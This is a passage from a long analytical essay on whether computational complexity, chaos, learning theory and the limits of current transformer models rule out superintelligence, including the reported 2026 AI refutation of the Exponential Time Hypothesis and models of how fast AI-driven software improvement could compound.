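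Protein folding shows why typical cases can be easier than the worst case. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its folded shape largely determines what it does. If each of 100 links could take three positions, the chain would have 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes. In the 1990s computer scientists proved that finding the lowest-energy shape in simplified models is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. The proof covers arbitrary chains, including ones that no organism makes. Evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably, often in less than a second. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system from 2020, learned from known structures to predict new ones, often about as accurately as laboratory experiments. It is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives and for those with no fixed shape.

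### Naam's argument and Gwern's reply

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used complexity to argue against an intelligence explosion in "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears", which Gwern quotes. Naam observes that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, but modelling molecules is still hard because the work grows much faster than the number of atoms. Designing minds may be hard for the same reason. He writes that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

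This arithmetic conflicts with its own premise. If a team of intelligence 1 built an AI of intelligence 2, the team managed a task of difficulty 4. The AI is twice as capable as the team, so it can manage difficulty 8 and build a successor of intelligence √8, or about 2.8, which is 41 percent above its own.

In a second post, Naam explicitly assumes that an intelligence of 1 can build one of 2, and his conclusion holds up better. Each generation gains less than the one before, and the series levels off at 4. That ceiling depends heavily on how fast difficulty grows. If difficulty grows as intelligence to the power d, the ceiling is 2^(d/(d−1)), which is about 2.8 when d is 3 and 2,048 when d is 1.1. When d is 1, there is no ceiling. No theorem gives the value of d or shows that intelligence is a quantity that obeys such a formula. Naam also leaves out hardware growth, except for what the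 AI itself contributes in his second post.

Gwern reconstructs an argument that computational complexity will keep AI's long-term effects small. In this argument, most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals and earns only slightly larger rewards. He disputes every premise. Agents can accept approximate answers or change the problem, such as by painting lines on a warehouse floor for robots to follow. Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, so two machines whose running times grow at the same rate can differ a thousandfold in speed, and small advantages on single tasks can compound. Gwern quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who points out that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit brains as much as computers, so it can't explain why machines would stop near the human level.

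Gwern says that any one of his objections destroys the argument, and he is right if the argument is meant as a proof that AI will have little effect. But some problems are hard in ordinary cases, and people have chosen them for that reason. Cryptographers, for example, rely on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes, where an approximate answer is useless. Gwern's own account of the US National Security Agency suggests that an able attacker steals the key or exploits faulty software rather than try to solve the mathematical problem.

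### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A proof that P ≠ NP would leave open how slow the best SAT algorithm must be. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger statement, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), about formulas with at most three variables per clause. Under ETH, there is some constant c above zero for which no algorithm can solve every such formula with n variables in 2^(cn) steps. Hundreds of results about other problems depend on ETH.

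On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved ETH. Genewein and colleagues call the results "candidate refutations". *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of the new algorithms as 2 to a power proportional to n × log log n / √(log n). The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero, so for every constant c > 0, the exponent is below cn once n is large enough. But the factor shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the constant of proportionality left out, it is about 0.66 when n is 2^100 and still 0.13 when n is 2^10,000.

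The refutations have held up so far, but the independent review had not reached a verdict by early November (ShiftDelete.Net, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*, 7 November 2026). NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that both companies published versions of their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI's checked version proves a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but that bound still refutes ETH, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise the review with Ryan Williams of MIT. Williams told AFP that he felt "vindicated" because he had long doubted the hypothesis (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

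Brunner and colleagues treat ETH as false, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) refers to preprints that "claim to refute" it. A faulty step is unlikely because a computer checked the proofs, but reviewers still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the negation of ETH.

None of this yields a usable program. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that, even with the paper's improvements, Anthropic's method would beat the best earlier algorithms only on formulas with more than about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. The paper is a single-author preprint written with the help of Claude models, and its exact figure is too uncertain to rely on, but the method would be useless in practice even if the estimate were too high by an enormous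 factor.

Brunner and colleagues show that most of the results that depended on ETH also follow, in a slightly weaker form, from the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It holds that, for every ε above zero, no algorithm solves all SAT formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps. For example, ETH implies that finding a route through every point of a flat network of n points takes a number of steps whose exponent grows at least as fast as √n. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n raised to any power below one half, such as n^0.49.

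By contrast, the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best answer, may have been proved. On the blog where he published *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), Aaronson announced a talk by Dana Moshkovitz titled "The Unique Games Conjecture – Proved (!!?)".

| Statement | Status in November 2026 | What it rules out if true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The halting problem is undecidable | Theorem | A program that can tell, for every program, whether it stops |
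| Chess on boards of any size takes exponential time | Theorem | Fast perfect play on ever larger boards |
| P ≠ NP | Unproven | A fast, exact solution for every SAT formula |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | Unproven | Solving SAT in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Apparently false | Solving 3-SAT with an exponent that grows more slowly than n |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Proof announced | If P ≠ NP, fast approximations better than certain thresholds |

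In October 2026, AI apparently refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which someone could have cited a month earlier as a firm limit on superintelligence. The apparent refutation did not change how hard SAT is to solve in practice.

### A claimed proof that AI cannot learn human-like behaviour

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that nobody can feasibly build human-like AI by learning from data. It calls any system that appears in the near future a "decoy" at best.

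Van Rooij and colleagues define a problem called AI-by-Learning. A learner receives examples of situations, each paired with a human-like behaviour, drawn from some probability distribution. It must produce a program, no longer than a set limit, that behaves in a human-like way meaningfully more often than chance. This is a low standard, and they make the task easier still by allowing the learner perfect data and any method.

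They then connect the task to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that complexity theorists already know to be hard. Each example in Perfect-vs-Chance is a string of bits labeled 0 or 1. The problem is to determine which of two cases holds, given that one of them does: either some short program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The reduction has three steps.

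1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. If it beats chance, a perfect program exists, and if it does not, none does.

A fast learner would therefore provide a fast algorithm, possibly one that makes random choices, for Perfect-vs-Chance and thus for every problem in NP. Almost no complexity theorist believes this is possible, though nobody has proved it impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI-by-Learning is intractable, meaning that the computation it needs becomes infeasible as the situations get longer.

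Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the distribution of the data. The second step works only if the learner must handle any distribution, including labels constructed to be nearly impossible to learn. Human behaviour has one particular, highly structured distribution. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that learning remains hard on such data. They would also have to account for a learning system's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to find some patterns more readily than others.

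Guerzhoy's objection succeeds. If the proof worked for human behaviour, one could replace "human-like behaviour" with "the correct name of a handwritten digit" and prove that no machine can feasibly learn to read digits. But small networks do so with more than 99 percent accuracy. The theorem applies to learners that must succeed on every distribution, and no developer needs such a learner. His reply doesn't show that current methods will reach human ability, and theorems specifically about transformers are a separate question.

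### AIXI, the ideal learner

Learning costs data as well as computation, and AIXI shows how little data a learner could need if computation were free. The measure of intelligence on which no agent can beat AIXI, the Legg-Hutter score, is a sum over all computable environments:

Score = Σ 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces that environment. An environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Because AIXI is optimal only on average, another agent can beat it in a particular case. For example, someone who already knows the combination of a safe will open the safe sooner than AIXI, which has to work out the combination.

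AIXI makes predictions with a method that Ray Solomonoff invented in the 1960s. Genewein and colleagues describe the method as the most data-efficient on average over all computable environments. When it predicts a sequence of bits, its error on each bit is the gap between the predicted probability and the true one. The expected total of the squared errors is at most about 0.35 × K, however long the sequence continues, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that can reproduce the source of the sequence. If K is 1,000, the expected total is at most about 350.

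No computer can run AIXI, because computing K requires finding the shortest program that reproduces an environment. That means knowing which shorter candidates run forever, which is the halting problem again. Genewein and colleagues note that the simplest approximations need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains. The theory also does not easily cover an agent that is part of its own world, because AIXI considers only computable environments, and an environment containing AIXI would not be computable. A recent extension of the theory addresses this.

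A machine could be far more capable than any person and still be far less capable than AIXI, so AIXI's uncomputability doesn't show that nobody can build a superintelligence. Chess programs beat people even though no computer can calculate perfect chess play in practice.

### Chaos and pinball

Even an ideal learner has to work from measurements, and in a chaotic system small measurement errors grow exponentially. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that this makes some important facts about the future unknowable at any level of intelligence. Heninger (2023) works out an example for the group in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*.

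Three disks of radius R = 2 centimetres stand in a triangle, L = 5 centimetres apart, and a ball bounces between them without friction. Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance e.

1. The ball strikes the curved disk at a slightly different point, where the surface has turned by an angle of at least e/R.
2. Reflection doubles this, so the ball leaves at an angle that is wrong by at least 2e/R.
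3. By the time it has travelled the distance L to the next disk, its path is off by at least 2Le/R, which is 5e.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five, so N bounces multiply it by at least 5^N. An initial error of 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom, grows to at least 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk.

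Better instruments extend the prediction only slightly. A camera accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre allows a useful prediction for about six bounces. A camera 10,000 times more precise, which could locate the ball to within the width of an atom, adds fewer than six more. A better method of calculation wouldn't add any, because the geometry is already simple and exact.

Heninger attributes the limit at atomic scale partly to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which a more precise position means a less precise velocity. For an 80-gram pinball at walking pace, however, the principle alone would allow a precision of about 10^-17 metres, which is finer than atomic scale and enough to predict some 22 bounces. Heat and the uneven surfaces of real materials limit prediction much earlier. But Heninger's conclusion hardly depends on the exact limit, since making the measurement ten million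 times more precise adds only ten bounces.

People can still sometimes control the outcome of a chaotic system. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps where its path is predictable. A commenter on *superintelligence is not omniscience* makes the same point about the weather, which people deal with mainly by preparing for whatever comes. The post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that nobody can forecast the weather more than two weeks ahead, but argues that such limits would not stop a superintelligence from outsmarting people. Gwern cites the remark "All processes that are unstable we shall control," which is attributed to John von Neumann.

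In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed nudges can hold a chaotic system on a regular path. A pinball player who could measure the ball after every bounce and push it slightly would only have to correct the error from one bounce at a time. Steering this way requires frequent measurements and the means to act on them, so an agent that has only one chance to act, or that cannot reach the system at all, still faces the limit on prediction.

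Designers can also avoid the problem by choosing things that behave predictably. The AI researchers in claim C could look for a factory made of stiff parts that tolerate small errors, if such a design exists, rather than predict how every possible arrangement of molecules behaves.

### DeepMind's table of limits

Genewein and colleagues collect the limits on superintelligence under six headings. The right-hand column applies them to the example scenario.

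| Limit | What it covers | Effect on the example scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, the energy cost of erasing bits, and maximum speed and memory | Does not exclude claim A |
| Real time | Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately enough run at the world's own pace | Could delay claim C |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible to make, and making the others takes time and energy | Could delay or exclude claim C |
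| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements limit prediction and control | Excludes designs for claim C that need perfect precision |
| Complexity theory | Some problems take too much computation, though often only in the worst case | No known bound excludes claim B |
| Logic | Undecidable problems and unprovable statements | Excludes a perfect general test of new software for claim B |

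In the caption, Genewein and colleagues warn that these limits "do not easily allow for making predictions" about concrete abilities, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a whole human brain, or restoring the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. To apply a theorem to one of these tasks, someone would have to state it as a formal problem and then show that the cases that arise in practice are the hard ones. Van Rooij and colleagues stated human-like behaviour as a formal problem but did not show that the practical cases are the hard ones, and nobody has done either for ageing.

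Theorists have proved a minimum number of comparisons for sorting and found methods that come close to it. A program that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case and nearly as many on average. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, never needs more than 19 million. No future software, whoever writes it, can therefore make sorting by comparison a million times more efficient, although a program written for whole numbers can sort them without comparing them. Nobody has proved a similar minimum for training an AI model or doing AI research, so complexity theory currently gives no reason to accept or reject claim B.

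## Whether the limits of current AI models will last

No known theorem about computing in general rules out the example scenario, but today's AI models may have faults of their own that will keep them from doing a researcher's job. People who point to such a fault may mean that a particular model fails at a task now, that no model of the same design could do it, or that no later design will either.

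A model's mistake doesn't always come from a limit of its design. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 every time. The correct answer is 1. Language models receive text as tokens (here D, EEP, SEE and K) and not as single letters, which could seem to explain the error. But DeepSeek-R1, from the same company, also reads tokens and counts correctly, because it spells out the word before it answers.

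One test is enough to show that a current model fails at a task. Showing that its design can't do the task requires a proof about the design, or a failure that persists however developers train and use it. Showing that no later design will do it requires a limit that applies to every machine. No such limit can exist for a task that people already do, because the brain is a physical system that does it.

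### What a transformer can compute in one pass

If someone lines up five cups, swaps them many times, and gives you a list of the swaps, you can work out the final order by tracking the cups as you read. A transformer that has to answer straight away can't do this, because it has a fixed number of layers and so performs a fixed number of steps in a row, however long the list is. It can, however, do a great deal at once in each step.

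*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that such a transformer can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. The circuits may get wider as the input gets longer, but not deeper. If some widely believed conjectures hold, a single pass can't solve every system of linear equations or every planning problem. The cup puzzle is probably outside TC⁰ too, according to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024).

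The theorem assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have limited precision, but this matters little, because *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) proves the same bound for far higher precision than any practical machine would use. The theorem also applies only when inputs are long enough. A transformer could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a thousand swaps and twenty for a million. If training found this method, a model with a hundred layers might handle any list a person would give it.

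The theorem's relevance depended on its assumption that the model answers after one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal pointed out in 2022 that their proof does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output. Language models already generated text that way at the time, and since 2024 developers have trained them to write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

### Letting the model write down its steps

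*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much these written steps add depends on how their number grows with the length of the input, n.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ | Which of two letters occurs more often |
| About log n | Slightly more at best | No known problem where this helps |
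| About n | Anything that needs only a fixed amount of memory, and some harder problems | The order of the five cups |
| About n² | Some problems that need a search | Whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the class P | Systems of linear equations |

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one change to the tape. To read a position on the tape, the transformer uses attention to find the most recent change there. The text therefore serves as the memory that a single pass lacks.

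The result shows that suitable parameters exist for a slightly modified transformer, but not that training would find them. The number of steps can also become impractical, since n² is already a million tokens for a network with 1,000 places.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on small transformers, using a puzzle much like the one with the cups. Models that wrote out every step solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 shuffles. When the researchers erased the steps just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Models that had never learned to write steps solved short lists but failed on longer ones, and adding layers only increased the length at which they failed.

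He and colleagues also erased the reasoning of larger, publicly available models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, and accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences didn't reduce accuracy, but shuffling the tokens reduced it as much as erasing them did. These results are harder to interpret, because nobody knows how well a model could do on such problems in a single pass. Some of the loss may occur because the models had learned to rely on the reasoning that the researchers erased.

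The 2022 theorem still applies to any transformer that has to answer at once, however much it is trained. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any design as parallel as the transformer would have the same limit. A model can avoid the limit by writing out steps, but this takes longer because it must finish each token before starting the next. This is another reason why tokens per second matter more than raw arithmetic for claim A.

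### A proof that hallucination is inevitable

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims to prove that nobody can eliminate them. The proof resembles Turing's argument about the halting problem.

1. List the models in some set, at every stage of their training, as M0, M1, M2 and so on. List all possible questions as Q0, Q1, Q2 and so on.
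2. Invent a world in which the correct answer to Q0 is something other than M0's answer, the correct answer to Q1 is something other than M1's answer, and so on down the list.
3. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that a model will always hallucinate on some questions, however large or well trained it is. A variation of the argument extends this to infinitely many questions for every model.

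The proof is valid, but its invented world has little in common with ours. The correct answers there depend on the models' outputs, unlike real facts such as the capital of France. The theorem shows that no program can learn every computable set of answers. The same would be true of people if a computer could in principle imitate a brain, so the theorem gives no reason to expect machines to stay less reliable than people.

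Xu and colleagues mention two exceptions to their result. A model that responds "I don't know" is not hallucinating, and a model that can consult a database has information that the theorem assumes it lacks. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that uses a database and a calculator to answer a fixed set of questions and simple sums, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. But their program would be nearly useless. Developers want a model that answers new questions, and Xu and colleagues are right that any such model will be wrong in some possible world.

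Being wrong about infinitely many questions may not matter much in practice. A model could fail on every question longer than a billion words without any user noticing. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts a version of the theorem but argues that hallucinations can still be made very rare.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how often a base model will hallucinate. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20 percent of birthdays. Further training could teach it to admit ignorance, but nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing. The researchers suggest telling models to answer only if they are, say, more than 90 percent sure, and subtracting nine points for each wrong answer. Three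 of the four researchers work at OpenAI, which benefits if people think hallucination can be fixed, but anyone can check the argument.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Experiments can also suggest a lasting limit. In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models (models trained to write out their steps) on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty.

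One was the Tower of Hanoi, which starts with a stack of disks of different sizes on one of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so five disks need at least 31 moves and ten need at least 1,023.

Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on easy puzzles and much better on harder ones, but both kinds failed almost completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less, although they were well short of their output limit. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

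Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He later described the reply as partly a joke and admitted that it contained mistakes, but two of its objections were serious. One was that the larger Towers of Hanoi need more moves than a model has room to write down. When Lawsen instead asked models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they wrote one easily. The other was that the Apple study counted it as a failure when models didn't solve impossible versions of a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river by boat. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people.

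The river-crossing objection is correct, but the objection about length explains only part of the Hanoi results. If each move takes about ten tokens, a model with room for 64,000 tokens can write out the solution for twelve disks, but the models were already failing at around eight to ten. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues confirmed both points in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025). They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, and the models still had difficulty at about eight disks. The models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

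In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported a run of 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. They asked a small language model for one move at a time, and for each move they sampled answers until one was far enough ahead in the votes. The researchers supplied the method and divided up the task, so the experiment did not test whether the model could have found the solution by itself. It does show that the collapse came from asking one model to write out everything in one attempt, and that a system built around a similar model need not have the same limit.

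### The ARC-AGI record

François Chollet, a software engineer, devised the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it has not seen before. In each task, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025.

A month later, a sceptic in an online forum used the new test to argue that AI was not on a path to AGI. The sceptic listed the scores of OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to o3-mini, all at or near zero, and said a chart of them would be mostly flat. Others replied that low initial scores were to be expected because the test's designers had chosen tasks that current models fail.

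OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 percent in May 2025, and ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5 percent in July 2026. The earlier flat scores were a poor guide to the trend, because a test on which every model scores zero can't show whether the models are improving. The sceptic had not predicted that the scores would stay low, though, and had said that even a perfect score would only be a step towards AGI.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small games without instructions. Players have to work out the goal and how to reach it by trial and error. People can solve all of the games, while the best AI score at release was 0.50 percent. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (the software that passes the game to the model and manages what it remembers). The model scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's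 own way of managing the model's context.

The standard score is fairer for comparing the model with others. But the model's two scores differ by 37 points, which shows that some of its failures came from how the software handled its memory. Someone who saw only the lower score might have blamed the model for those failures.

ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and the scores don't show that it is. The games are short and have definite goals, and a player soon finds out whether a move worked, whereas a researcher may spend months on a question without knowing whether it has an answer. Developers can also train for the kind of task in a test once it is public. The scores are better evidence about the sceptics' claims than about AGI, because twice a failure that looked like a deep fault of current AI mostly disappeared within about a year.

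### What current models may still lack

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, but he expects other designs to do so eventually.

One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. When e is one in a thousand, that is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005 percent for 10,000. As with the theorem about single passes, the mathematics is right but depends on a weak assumption, here that errors are independent and nothing can undo them. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back, and Meyerson and colleagues used voting to correct errors before they could spread.

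LeCun also compares a language model with a child. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at two megabytes per second, has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes through the eyes. A large language model is trained on about the same amount of data in text, which would take a person more than 100,000 years to read. LeCun concludes that text alone can't teach a machine how the physical world works. However, much of what reaches the eyes is repetitive, and people born blind develop normal intelligence without visual input. The comparison therefore supports the claim that machines need video less well than it supports the claim that text leaves out a great deal.

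Weak continual learning is a more serious problem. Developers normally stop changing a model's parameters after release. The model can keep notes and read them later, but it doesn't acquire a skill from a week's work the way a person would. Retraining a neural network on new material can make it lose older skills. Machines also tend to need far more practice than people. One critic estimates that AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, played the equivalent of 60,000 years of games against itself, at least 2,500 times as long as a professional player needs.

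Language models also have trouble with long texts. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used information at the beginning or end of a long text more reliably than information in the middle. Newer models accept much longer texts, but they don't necessarily make good use of all the information in them.

In 2024, Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati tested how well o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, could plan. It solved 97.8 percent of a set of block-stacking problems, but only 52.8 percent when they replaced the names of the actions with misleading words. A robust planner would have done equally well on both, because the underlying problems were the same.

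These results are too old to show what the best models of late 2026 can do. Genewein and colleagues list several recent achievements, including the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. AI systems also found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, checked them and drafted repairs. Such long jobs are hard to do without some ability to plan and keep track of earlier work. The same list includes a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In late 2025, a sceptic had still asked why no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any field. None of these achievements shows that a model has learned a new skill on the job, so continual learning remains the best candidate for a lasting weakness of the present design.

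### Are unknown future designs evidence?

A common reply to all such objections is that researchers will find a better design if the present one stalls. On this view, AI companies put most of their effort into improving what already works, but would move their researchers to new ideas as soon as existing methods stopped producing gains. Genewein and colleagues count a change of design as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. They also think progress with present methods could reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

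The reply is effective against the claim that no successor will ever overcome a fault. Anyone making that claim has to rule out every possible design, including those nobody has thought of, and for continual learning the brain is already a counterexample. But the reply doesn't show that a scenario is plausible, because we can't name the steps toward a design that nobody can describe, or check a date for it.

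Past progress gives some reason to expect improvements that nobody can yet describe. Algorithms have been getting more efficient for over a decade, and Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gain to many small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. It is reasonable to expect more of these small changes. But the trend measures how much computation a model needs to do a known task, so we can't use it to predict when, or whether, someone will give models an ability they don't have.

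A new ability may not need a new architecture, either. Writing out steps greatly extended what transformers could compute, and this mostly required developers to change how they trained and used the models. This makes LeCun's position hard to test, because people will disagree about whether a language model with an added long-term memory and a model of the physical world is still a language model.

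A design that someone has described is better evidence, even if it doesn't work yet. LeCun favours systems that learn by predicting a compact summary of what will happen in a video, rather than every pixel. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, learned this way from more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, it could plan how the arm should pick up objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. This is a long way from human-level intelligence, but researchers can measure its progress each year.

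For claim A, a known design and an unknown one would differ mainly in how the researchers learn. Each of the million researchers would have 50 years of working time in one calendar year. If they learned nothing from it except what they could write in their notes, they might repeat each other's mistakes on an enormous scale. Operators might solve this using only existing methods, by collecting the researchers' results every few weeks, training a new version of the model on them, and replacing all the copies. Someone could test this today with a thousand copies, and the result would be better evidence about claim A than any prediction about what researchers might invent.

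## Whether AI that improves AI can get around a shortage of hardware

The scenario in Claim A could need about 50 gigawatts, far more than any one site can supply today. Defenders of such scenarios usually answer that AI will find better software, so the same work will need fewer chips. An eightfold saving would cut the 50 gigawatts to about six. Claim B involves a millionfold saving in a year. Whether AI could achieve either saving depends on how quickly software improvements get harder to find while AI takes over the search.

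### The number r

Economists measure this with a number called r. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, defines it as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each time software doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

Suppose AI does all the research and r is 2. By the time cumulative research has doubled, software has doubled twice, so the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers. The next doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work, but four times as many researchers finish it in half the time, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, the first doubling of research adds only 41 percent more researchers. The next doubling still takes twice as much work, so it takes them 41 percent longer. If r is exactly 1, software keeps doubling at a steady rate.

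The model comes from Charles Jones's 1995 work on economic growth. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI:

Speed of improvement = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, R is the current research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if people or machines working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as technology advances. If research effort grows in proportion to A, then r is λ/β.

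### Claim B as a calculation

The following is an illustration, not a forecast. A millionfold gain is 20 doublings. Suppose the first takes four months, AI does all the research, and no work is duplicated (λ = 1). Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Eightfold gain (3 doublings) | Millionfold gain (20 doublings) | Last of the 20 doublings |
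| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.71 | 9 months | 14 months | 4 hours |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 11 months | 33 months | 2 weeks |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 80 months | 4 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 14 months | 55 years | 9 years |

The value of r matters enormously for a millionfold gain, but hardly at all for an eightfold shortage of chips. With an r of 2, the millionfold gain would still come two months after claim B's deadline. Meeting the deadline takes an r of about 2.4.

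The starting pace matters too. Doubling every four months gives an eightfold gain in a year. At the trend of threefold a year, the first doubling would take 7.6 months and every total time would be nearly twice as long. But the million fast researchers in claim A might start much faster than today's laboratories. If their first doubling took two days, they could reach a millionfold gain within a year even with an r of 0.8.

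Claim B doesn't strictly require acceleration, either. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI could make research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve. If the trend were sixfold growth a year, a steady tenfold speed-up would produce a millionfold gain in about nine months.

The totals in the table assume that r stays constant. If r were 2 for the first five doublings and 0.8 from then on, the millionfold gain would take seven and a half years instead of 14 months. If r fell to 0.8 after ten doublings instead, the gain would take 18 months, because by then each doubling would take a few days. Duplicated work also changes the totals. If doubling the number of researchers sped up the work by only 41 percent (λ = 0.5), the total for an r of 2 would be 24 months instead of 14.

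### How well anyone knows r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07, with a 95 percent range from 0.45 to 2.52. If the first doubling takes four months, claim B would take four and a half years at an r of 1.07, just under a year at 2.52, and about six million years at 0.45.

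The range is so wide partly because nobody has measured software progress well. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of its rate from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of making a model. If research effort triples each year, these estimates imply an r between 0.4 and 2.1. Tadepalli finds that the rate of software progress accounts for more of the uncertainty about an explosion than all his other inputs combined.

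The figures for research effort are also poor. Staff counts include people who do no research, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what companies spend on running AI for research. Many of the software estimates measure the computation needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computation needed to run each one.

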